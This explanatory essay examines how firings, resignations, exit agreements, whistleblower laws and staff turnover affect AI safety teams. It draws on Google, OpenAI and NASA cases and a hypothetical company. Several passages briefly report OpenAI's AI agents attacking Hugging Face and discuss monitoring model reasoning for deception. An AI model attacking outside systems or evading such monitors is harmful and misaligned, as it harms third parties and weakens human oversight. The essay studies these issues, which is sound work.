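Dismissals and resignations sometimes depend on what an employee has said, which is rarely true of layoffs. A company can fire someone to punish dissent or for ordinary misconduct, and an employee can resign in protest or for a better job. Colleagues usually hear a few sentences from each side and have to guess the reason, so they may believe it was something the person said even when it wasn't. Their guess affects whether they report the next problem they find.

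Suppose five people at Marlow, the company with the CV assistant, notice the same dangerous flaw, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 3%. If a colleague's dismissal lowers each person's chance to 20%, the chance that nobody reports the flaw rises to about 33%. This happens even if Marlow had an excellent reason to fire the colleague, as long as the five suspect that it didn't.

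### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI research team. In 2020 they and several others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the problems with ever larger language models, such as their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. That November, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied that she would remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected to the paper. Otherwise, she said, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group of women and their allies, criticizing Google's record on diversity.

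On 2 December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation and was making it effective immediately because parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, told staff that she had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline and that the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient.

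Gebru and Google agree about much of what happened. Gebru offered to leave under certain conditions, but Google chose the date, so "fired" describes the last step better than "resigned". Companies do not normally part with a research manager over missing citations, so whether the paper had flaws is a separate question. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Mitchell criticized Google's treatment of Gebru and, according to press reports, used a script to search her own work emails for evidence of it. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be accurate, because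 someone can break a real security rule while gathering evidence of unfair treatment.

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put its responsible AI researchers, including the Ethical AI team, under Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president. Dean announced new procedures for sensitive departures. Samy Bengio, the research manager both women had reported to, resigned that April.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

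Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, and most said little about why. Their exit agreements may partly explain this. A confidentiality agreement protects particular information, such as the test results of an unreleased model, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it uses only public facts.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused, although he said his equity was about 85% of his family's wealth.

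Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision that allowed this. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. The threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out, since people who signed kept their equity.

Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It did not release them from confidentiality. That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the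 signatories offered few details. This is a little unfair, because the signatories had agreed to keep those details secret, but without them readers could not judge how serious the risks were.

A month later, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures, and it later published a policy on how staff can raise concerns.

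OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says that human resources had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security against Chinese espionage. He says the main official reason for his dismissal was a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers months before. OpenAI said that the concerns he took to the board did not lead to his dismissal.

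OpenAI could also limit what people published while they still worked there. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Miles Brundage, who left that October, also said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to Fortune. But he left on good terms, and Altman commented on a draft of his farewell post. Brundage expected people to take his warnings more seriously once they no longer came from industry.

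### The exits of February 2026

In February 2026, KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, wrote of OpenAI that "alarm bells came from three different employees this week." Only one of them, the researcher Zoë Hitzig, had resigned. She wrote in the New York Times that she had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT because it could be used to manipulate people. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Another of the three, an engineer, wrote on X about the threat he felt from AI and alluded to job losses.

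OpenAI had fired the third, a senior safety executive named Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false". OpenAI also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who also disliked the plan could tell who was right without evidence about the alleged discrimination, and companies have good reasons to keep such evidence private.

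Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of safeguards research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the San Diego television station 10News, he warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to make an organization's values govern its actions. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

Tech Brew (2026), a technology newsletter, read these exits as a sign of a wider ethical problem, though it acknowledged that turnover at large technology companies is normal. It also counted two people who left xAI with friendly farewells, which makes the group too mixed to show a trend. Hitzig's resignation is the most informative because she named a particular decision, which readers can compare with what OpenAI does with its advertisements. Sharma's letter may describe something more serious, but it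 is much harder to check.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. On 9 October the company defended the firings as a response to a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

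OpenAI had asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents came to attack Hugging Face that July, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. He says OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. When Forlini (2026) asked about the firings for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specific reasons, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

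The other two describe different conduct. Wang, a program manager, says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had given her this access for recruiting and that IT did not remove it when she asked. They say the executive's messages appeared among her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

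Balesni worked with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff read it for signs of deception or other trouble. Some new designs could make this reasoning impossible to read, and Balesni wanted the companies to agree on limits. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

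The three also deny giving The Information the material for its September article about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model. They argue that the leak damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits, which is a plausible reason not to leak. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of this leak.

Later in October, press reports said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them, and requested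 answers by 13 November.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, because many people who work on security use them routinely and a company that finds them cannot check what its employees sent. OpenAI may therefore have lost trust in the three without being able to show that they revealed anything.

Korbak's argument that talking to METR was his job addresses the charge that he should not have spoken to METR at all, but not a charge that he told METR something he should have withheld or used the wrong channel. The letter concedes that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the investigation. If so, a reasonable person could have broken a rule that was a few days old or that nobody had explained. The written policy in force on the day of a particular message would largely settle this, but neither side has published it.

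OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding the specifics, and California generally lets employers fire people without giving a reason. But its silence makes the effect on other staff worse. If OpenAI had said, for example, that the employees were fired for forwarding a certain kind of document, others could avoid doing the same. Without such details, the safest course for a cautious employee is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak and colleagues fear that staff will do this, and they asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

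Before the firings, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition that popularized Wang's term "pacing", so open disagreement was evidently common there. If far fewer employees sign the next petition of this kind, that would be some evidence of a chilling effect, though some might not sign because they disagree with it.

### What the law covers

Suppose Leila tests models for Marlow in California. She finds that a new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, but the vice-president wants to launch the model anyway. Omar, who works for an outside testing vendor, and Niamh, a Marlow employee in Dublin, have seen the same results.

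California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects some people who report dangers from those models. The European Union has a general whistleblower directive, which member states have turned into national laws. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

| | SB 53 (California) | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
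|---|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, job applicants, the self-employed, trainees, volunteers, managers and shareholders | Employees and independent contractors |
| Contractors | Not mentioned | Included, as are people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Included |
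| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of California's frontier AI rules | Breaches of EU law in certain fields | Violations of federal law, and failures to deal with serious dangers from AI |
| To whom | Managers, certain colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | The employer or a public authority; the public in some cases | The employer, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

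SB 53 covers Leila but probably not Omar. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, explicitly counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees. SB 53 has no such wording, so a court would have little reason to include them.

SB 53 also does not cover most responsible AI or trust and safety staff. The reviewer who found that the CV assistant penalized career breaks is not covered, because she does not assess catastrophic risks. Even a product engineer who came across the pathogen results by chance would not be covered, because handling such risks is not the engineer's job. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, so it might help the reviewer if the assistant broke a discrimination law.

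### The manager and the internal channel

Leila tells her manager first. SB 53 protects her report if she has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If Marlow fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, Marlow must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

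That standard is hard for an employer to meet, but the dismissals at Google and OpenAI suggest that Marlow might meet it by finding a rule the employee broke. Most people who handle sensitive results for years have at some point sent a file to the wrong place. Marlow would also have to show that it fires other people for the same mistake.

The law also protects only Leila's job, and does not require her manager to act on her report. The House Democrats wrote, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that when OpenAI later replayed the events with new monitors, the monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees seem to have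 been right about an important problem, but their warning changed little.

Under California's SB 53, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, which lets them report concerns without going through their manager. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates and brief its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. The EU whistleblower directive provides similar rights, requiring companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months.

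Anonymity does not help much in a small team. If only Leila and one colleague ran the pathogen tests, the vice-president can guess who wrote the report. The channel is more useful for creating a dated record that directors received the warning, so they cannot easily say later that nobody told them.

### The outside evaluator

Leila might prefer to tell an evaluator such as METR, whose staff can understand the results and have no launch date to meet. SB 53 would not protect her for doing so, because it does not list private evaluators as recipients, and the federal bill would leave the same gap. Her protection would then depend on Marlow's contract with the evaluator and on what her job allows her to share, a point on which Korbak and OpenAI disagree.

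The EU directive partly solves the problem by letting a company appoint an outside organization to run its internal reporting channel. If Marlow's Irish subsidiary appointed an evaluator to do this, Niamh's report to the evaluator would count as a report to her employer.

Marlow could protect all three with a page of instructions. The page could name the staff who may speak to the evaluator, list what they may share without asking, and require them to use a channel that keeps copies. It could also promise that staff may raise any safety concern with the evaluator in private. The copies would protect the company too, because it could check afterwards what its employees had said.

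### The regulator

SB 53 lets Leila take the pathogen results to the state attorney general or a federal authority without telling Marlow first, and it bars contracts that would prevent this. She does not need to show that Marlow has broken a law if the danger is serious enough. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements also concerned reporting to authorities, and a clause requiring the company's consent would defeat the purpose of such a report.

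Omar has to rely on partial protection from other laws. A 2016 federal trade secrets law gives both contractors and employees immunity if they confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It would stop Marlow from winning a trade secrets case against him, but it would not stop his vendor from firing him. If Marlow's shares were publicly traded and the company had misled investors about its tests, he could also rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the act also protects people who work for a public company's contractors. Neither law covers reports of a serious danger that breaks no law.

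Omar would be better protected in Dublin. The EU directive covers people who work for suppliers, so a moderator at Covalen, a Meta supplier, could qualify for protection if she reported that Meta was breaking EU law on its platforms. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. She could go straight to a public authority, and if her employer then fired her, it would have to prove that it had other reasons. But she would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken the law or was likely to.

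### The press

Leila's last option is to go public. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, so Marlow could fire her and perhaps sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. If she resigned first, Marlow could no longer fire her, but her duty of confidentiality would normally continue.

Former employees can still speak in general terms, and their warnings can influence politicians without revealing secrets. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that people who build AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Members of Congress responded by calling for new rules (BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). The speaker of New York's city council then asked Coxon to testify at an October hearing alongside representatives of AI companies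 (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Leila's case is different because "our new model is dangerous" would persuade few people without the test results.

The EU directive protects some disclosures to the press. Niamh could give a newspaper evidence of a breach if she had first reported it to a public authority and the authority had taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She could go to the newspaper at once if she had reasonable grounds to believe the breach posed an imminent danger to the public. Leila would have no protection under SB 53 for giving the newspaper the same documents, even if she had waited a year for the attorney general to act.

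## What knowledge is lost when staff leave or are moved

Most people who leave a safety team do so without a public dispute. They find a better job or move to another department, and a colleague inherits their files, which leave out much of what they knew.

Suppose Priya has tested models for four years at Marlow, the company with the CV assistant. Her main test asks each new model 100 questions about dangerous biology. If the model gives useful help on more than five, Marlow must add safeguards before launch. Priya chose five because four of the questions are so easy that every model answers them. She meant to replace those four but never found the time.

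Priya leaves, and her successor, Tom, notices the four easy questions and sensibly deletes them. He keeps the limit at five, as the policy states, but this makes the policy much weaker. Under Priya, a model that helped with two of the hard questions triggered the safeguards, but now a model can help with five and pass.

Priya also knew that an early bias test of the CV assistant had been misleading. It showed no penalty for career breaks because the breaks were on the second page of each CV and the assistant read only the first. She knew that engineers had once tried hiding all dates from the assistant and had given up after six weeks, when it started inferring gaps from the number of jobs. She also knew which engineer on the jobs site would adjust a filter the same afternoon if she sent him a good example, while the official queue takes a month. Few people would mention that kind of informal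 route in a handover document that their manager might read.

### People, records, routines and relationships

Management researchers call this kind of knowledge organizational memory. The standard reference is a 1991 article by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, which defines it as stored information from an organization's past that people can use in present decisions. More than 300 articles had cited the article by the time of *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, a study of how other researchers use it. According to *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010), the article locates this memory in five places: individuals, culture, the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, the organization's structure, and the physical workplace.

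In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson assume that Walsh and Ungson left internal records off their list by mistake. A simpler version with four stores of knowledge works well for a safety team. Two of these stores are routines, which correspond to Walsh and Ungson's procedures, and relationships, which cover the informal side of structure and culture.

| Store | Example at Marlow | If Priya leaves | If Priya moves to another department |
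|---|---|---|---|
| People | Why the limit is five | Lost, unless a colleague also knows | Available to anyone who thinks of asking her |
| Records | Test questions and past results | Kept, if Tom can find and interpret them | Kept, though she may lose access |
| Routines | Every model takes the test before launch | Continues, perhaps with nobody knowing why | Continues, if her old team still has the time |
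| Relationships | The engineer who fixes filters the same day | Lost | Weaker, since she has less reason to call him |

Walsh and Ungson's account of organizational memory is mainly a way of sorting knowledge. Fiedler and Welpe point out that Walsh and Ungson cite no quantitative studies of organizational memory, and few researchers had tested the idea in the two decades since.

To study how the stores work together, Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months observing a telephone hotline that answered employees' benefits questions at a Silicon Valley company. In the first moments of one call, an agent they call Joan used three software systems, the telephone system, and a piece of scrap paper. She did little with the information except copy it from one place to the next, and her skill lay mostly in knowing where to look.

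A record can therefore become useless when someone leaves, even if it survives. Priya's notes on the misleading bias test may still be on Marlow's servers, in a folder named after a canceled product. She would find them in a minute, but Tom has no reason to open that folder.

### Evidence from technology companies

The doctoral student who spent his internship looking for proof of real-world harm also told Ali and colleagues that his team had three different bosses in his three months there. He could not get knowledge that would have helped him do the job and avoid repeating projects others had tried. He thought managers were treating the organization chart like a website, constantly testing small changes to see what improved the metrics.

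This is one intern's experience, and interns rarely know much about a company's past. But a new permanent employee would have had the same trouble, because the people who could have explained the earlier projects kept changing. Ali and colleagues add that reorganizations could break the relationships ethics staff had taken time to build with product teams. The researchers inferred this rather than hearing it from the intern, but it is plausible because those staff relied heavily on persuasion.

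The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed tried to list their companies' machine learning models and record what data each one used and who was responsible for it, but documentation was usually poor or nonexistent. In some cases nobody understood a model from end to end because its original developers had left.

Those developers were not necessarily safety staff. The finding shows that departures elsewhere in a company slow safety work, because someone has to work out what a model does before assessing its harms. The ethics teams also had unwritten knowledge. An applied researcher who was among the first hires on a new team said it relied on "folk knowledge" about which systems to audit and which it could not yet audit for lack of data or time.

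Sometimes the person who knows most is also under the most pressure to leave. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who had to report a problem near launch, with no protection if he did.

Deng and colleagues found that documentation of responsible AI work has improved. In studies from 2022 and earlier, it was often missing, mainly because companies did not see why it mattered or reward people for writing it. This made it harder to pass knowledge between teams. In one field study, staff had recorded too little about why they chose particular metrics, so their evaluation results were later ambiguous.

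More recent studies describe standard documentation, often with designated staff to write it. Some companies also keep databases of user-reported failures, which would help a newcomer like Tom. But standards still differ between teams, it is often unclear who must keep documents current, and models can change faster than anyone can describe them. Practitioners also worry that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise. A form completed for compliance would probably record Marlow's limit of five without Priya's reason for it.

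Deng and colleagues also cite research showing that people learn much of this work on the job, from mentors and peers, which makes experienced colleagues hard to replace with a manual. The size of the loss is unknown because none of these studies measured how much a team knew before and after people left.

### How quickly a team loses what it knows

As a rough estimate, if a share *q* of a group leaves each year, a share (1 − *q*)^*t* remains after *t* years. At 30% a year, 34% of the group remains after three years (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). At 15% a year, 61% remains.

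A company may need only one person who remembers why it made a decision. If three people know the reason and 30% of staff leave each year, each of the three has a 66% chance of being gone after three years. But if their departures are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one remains.

| People who know the reason | Chance that at least one remains after three years, if 15% leave each year | The same, if 30% leave each year |
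|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 34% |
| 3 | 94% | 72% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

If Priya is the only one who knows why the limit is five, halving turnover from 30% to 15% raises the chance of keeping that knowledge from 34% to 61%. If she instead spends five minutes telling two colleagues, the chance rises to 72% even with turnover still at 30%.

But departures from a safety team are often not independent. Suppose that, on top of the usual 30% turnover, Marlow has a 10% chance each year of closing the team and laying everyone off. The team then has a 73% chance of surviving three years, and the chance that at least one of the three people remains falls from 72% to 52%. Telling more people on the team can't raise that second chance above 73%, even if the team has 50 members, so Priya would do better to tell someone in another department.

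The formula also holds only if everyone is equally likely to leave. Suppose three people leave a ten-person team each year and Marlow replaces them immediately. The team's turnover rate, the number of people who leave in a year divided by its average size, is 30%. If three original members leave in the first year and only the previous year's recruits leave after that, seven of the original ten are still there after three years. If only original members leave, one is left. The turnover rate is the same in both cases, but the second team has lost far more of its original members' knowledge.

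### NASA before the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident examined the shuttle program's staffing over the previous decade as well as the piece of insulating foam that had hit the left wing during launch.

The program's workforce, most of it employed by contractors, fell by 42% from 1993 to 2002, from 30,091 to 17,462. NASA's own staff on the program fell by 55%, from 3,781 to 1,718. Across the agency, NASA relied on buyouts, early retirement and normal departures, and froze hiring for most of the decade. This avoided layoffs but gave managers less control over which skills they lost. By early 2000, reviews had found "serious skill imbalances and an overtaxed core workforce", and NASA stopped the cuts and began hiring again.

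The board concluded that NASA had become worse at tracking launches, apparently because of cuts to its budget and camera staff. A camera that should have filmed the foam strike was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained, and no other camera had a clear view of the impact.

The closest parallel to Priya's test is a formula called Crater, which engineers used to estimate the foam damage to Columbia while it was in orbit. Earlier engineers had checked the formula against debris of about three cubic inches, and the foam was roughly 400 times larger. Boeing, a NASA contractor, had recently moved this kind of analysis from California to Houston, and the people using Crater after the move did not fully understand its limits. The analyst who ran it had little experience with it, and the engineers in California who knew the subject best were not actively involved in interpreting the results.

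Better use of Crater might not have saved the crew. Crater estimated damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the edge of the wing. Managers also declined to obtain pictures of the wing in orbit that engineers had requested.

Another episode shows that remembering a lesson is not always enough. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, NASA moved management of the shuttle program to its headquarters, as the commission investigating the accident had recommended. Ten years later, NASA's leaders moved it back to the Johnson Space Center in Texas. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, argued that this would restore the flawed arrangement that had existed before Challenger. The head of NASA heard him out several times but went ahead anyway, and O'Connor resigned.

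The comparison with AI companies has limits. NASA flew the same shuttles for more than 20 years, so a lesson from 1986 could still apply in 2003. AI developers replace their models within months, and some of what Priya knows about last year's model is already useless. Her knowledge of why a rule exists, or who will act on a warning, should last longer.

The NASA case also doesn't show how much the staff cuts were to blame. The board also criticized the agency's culture, budget and schedule pressure, and a 1994 review found that the earlier cuts had come mostly from greater efficiency. Still, NASA had more elaborate written procedures than most of the companies in the interview studies, and those procedures did not stop engineers from using a formula far outside its tested range.

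### What turnover does to performance elsewhere

Researchers have better measurements of knowledge loss in other industries. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) studied ambulance companies and their crews, and found that the companies lost some of the benefit of past experience, partly because workers' skills faded and partly because workers left. Turnover had about twice the effect of fading skills.

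Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, followed 268 stores of a retail chain for four years. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. But higher turnover did no measurable harm in stores whose managers kept closely to standard procedures.

Ambulance crews and shop assistants repeat similar tasks, so companies can write good procedures for them and quickly see when performance drops. Some safety work is like this, such as reviewing reports of fake employers. Marlow could probably replace a moderator with limited harm if its guidelines were good. Deciding whether a new kind of model is safe to launch is rarer and harder to reduce to a procedure, so the result from the well-run stores is less reassuring for that work. The ambulance evidence is also hard to apply directly, because nobody has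 a comparable measure of a safety team's performance.

### Where the knowledge goes

Knowledge that leaves a safety team can stay at the company. When Microsoft broke up most of its ethics and society team in 2022, most members took other jobs at the company. A former reviewer who joins a product group can spot a misleading test that her new colleagues would have trusted. A group that had no such expertise before clearly gains. But each person takes only part of what the team knew, and product groups that receive nobody get none of it.

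People who leave the company may also do similar work elsewhere. Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic the same month he resigned. The public may therefore lose less than the company, and could even gain if the new employer makes better use of the person. But general skills are easier to reuse in a new job than knowledge of one company's decisions. Priya can design a good biology test for a rival, but her reason for Marlow's limit of five is confidential and would be of little use there anyway.

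Good records can replace some of the knowledge lost when staff leave. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people at companies in German-speaking Europe, mostly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods. Companies with more standardized procedures scored higher on organizational memory, and the habit of writing knowledge down statistically accounted for the whole relationship. The survey relied on self-reports, so it is weak evidence about cause and effect, but it suggests that standard procedures help memory mainly when people also write down what they know.

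Some of the teams Ahlawat and colleagues studied built fairness measurements into the software that engineers already used to compare versions of a product. These measurements can keep running after the people who designed them leave. But Tom's test also kept running, with the wrong limit. Priya could have prevented this with a note beside the limit: "Every model answers four of these questions. If you delete them, lower the limit to one."

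AI tools make old records more useful, since they can search years of documents and explain unfamiliar code to a newcomer. But they can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down, and people sometimes have good cause not to do so, because a note that a test failed could embarrass a colleague or turn up in a lawsuit.

Some of an organization's knowledge is wrong or out of date, and newcomers may be the first to question it. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) used a computer simulation to show that moderate turnover can increase what an organization knows. The simulated recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. They helped because they held different beliefs, and because most of what the veterans knew was already in the organization's shared rules. Safety teams often don't meet this second condition, since much of what their veterans know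 is unwritten.

When staff leave or are moved, a company can lose the knowledge of why its good rules exist but keep its bad habits, because newcomers may adopt those habits before they can change them. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* (2003), an organization's culture can persist through reorganizations and changes of key personnel.

Tom was right to doubt the four easy questions. If he and Priya had worked together for a month, he could have asked her about the limit before he deleted them. That overlap is possible when a departure is planned, but not when a layoff takes effect the same day.

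## What staff changes do to safety commitments

When Tom changed Priya's test, he weakened Marlow's safety promise without changing its wording. Somebody has to carry out each part of a safety policy. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies for frontier models tend to cover when to test, when to halt development, who oversees the process and how the policy gets updated.

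### The jobs behind a promise

To test every new model for help with dangerous biology and hold back any that fails, Marlow needs people to do five jobs.

| Job | At Marlow | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test | Tom asks the model 100 questions | The launch waits if it needs his report; otherwise the model goes out untested |
| Judge the result | A committee decides whether six useful answers are a real danger | The people who want to launch interpret the result |
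| Stop the release | An executive refuses to sign | Nothing changes until a model fails |
| Keep the record | Tom files the answers and the committee's reasons | Nothing changes until somebody asks for them |
| Check from outside | A testing firm repeats part of the test | The public has only Marlow's word |

People quickly notice an empty post if it delays a launch, as it can when a review is compulsory. But if a company launches products unless somebody objects, the vacancy makes a launch slightly easier.

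A company can easily lose the power to stop a release without anyone noticing, because it rarely uses that power. Suppose one model in 20 fails the test, and Marlow launches ten models while the executive's post is vacant. There is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that all ten pass, in which case the vacancy has no visible effect. Missing records can stay hidden for years. A missing outside check is obvious only if somebody was expecting a report by a certain date.

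Rules that name a team can also fail when the team closes. If Marlow's monitoring software sends alerts to "the frontier safety team", the alerts may keep going to a mailbox that nobody reads.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes measures that partly protect its safety commitments from staff changes. The company's most urgent alerts about model behavior go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". Closing one team would leave two others to respond, though each might assume that the other was dealing with it. By November 2026, OpenAI also had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but someone still has to give the order.

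### The people OpenAI's framework relies on

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and that version was still in force in September 2026, although the company had changed a good deal in between.

| Job | Who does it under the framework | What is unclear after the changes of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test | "Our team" | Whether this is one team or several subject groups |
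| Judge the result | The Safety Advisory Group, working with the "safety organization leader" | Who chairs the group, and whether the leader is Saachi Jain or Mia Glaese |
| Stop the release | The chief executive or a person he designates; the board can reverse the decision | Whether Altman has designated anyone |
| Keep the record | "We" | Who is responsible |
| Check from outside | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and they are available | Who decides that a launch warrants it |

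The framework shares its name with the Preparedness team but does not assign the team any duties by name, so the team's reported closure, which OpenAI denies, would not contradict it. The closure would conflict with OpenAI's earlier update on its voluntary commitments, from February 2025, which described a preparedness team that identified, forecast and measured potentially catastrophic risks. A reader of that update would reasonably have expected to hear if the team closed.

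OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes to it. It is unclear who, if anyone, holds the post now. An empty post would not block changes, because the Safety Advisory Group, the head of Safety Systems and several other executives can also propose them.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can reappoint members to keep their experience. It can also decide on a release without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so launches could continue even if the group stopped meeting. It is unclear whether Sandhini Agarwal still chaired the group when she left the company in July 2026, or who replaced her.

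If the "safety organization leader" is Glaese rather than Jain, the person who helps the group oversee the framework is also responsible for some of the research that the framework may slow down.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest check in the framework. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, it has been a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured its power to halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy lawyers who opposed the restructuring, reports his testimony in a compliance review and found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Because the committee's members work part-time, they probably learn about most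 problems from OpenAI's safety staff, so cutting those staff could weaken the board's oversight too.

Some of the framework's promises are hard for an outsider to check. OpenAI promised to review the document at least once a year and "potentially update" it, but after 17 months it had published no update. It may have reviewed the document on time and decided not to change it, or it may have missed the review.

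OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level, for which it had not yet set safeguards. If a model reached that level first, the framework required OpenAI to halt the model's further development until the update. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet new, stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. In September it confirmed the Critical rating but had still not updated the framework.

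Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have settled in advance. OpenAI could reply that the new security requirements were the missing safeguards. Either way, the staff who ran the tests and judged the results seem to have done their jobs, but preparations for a "Critical" result were late.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

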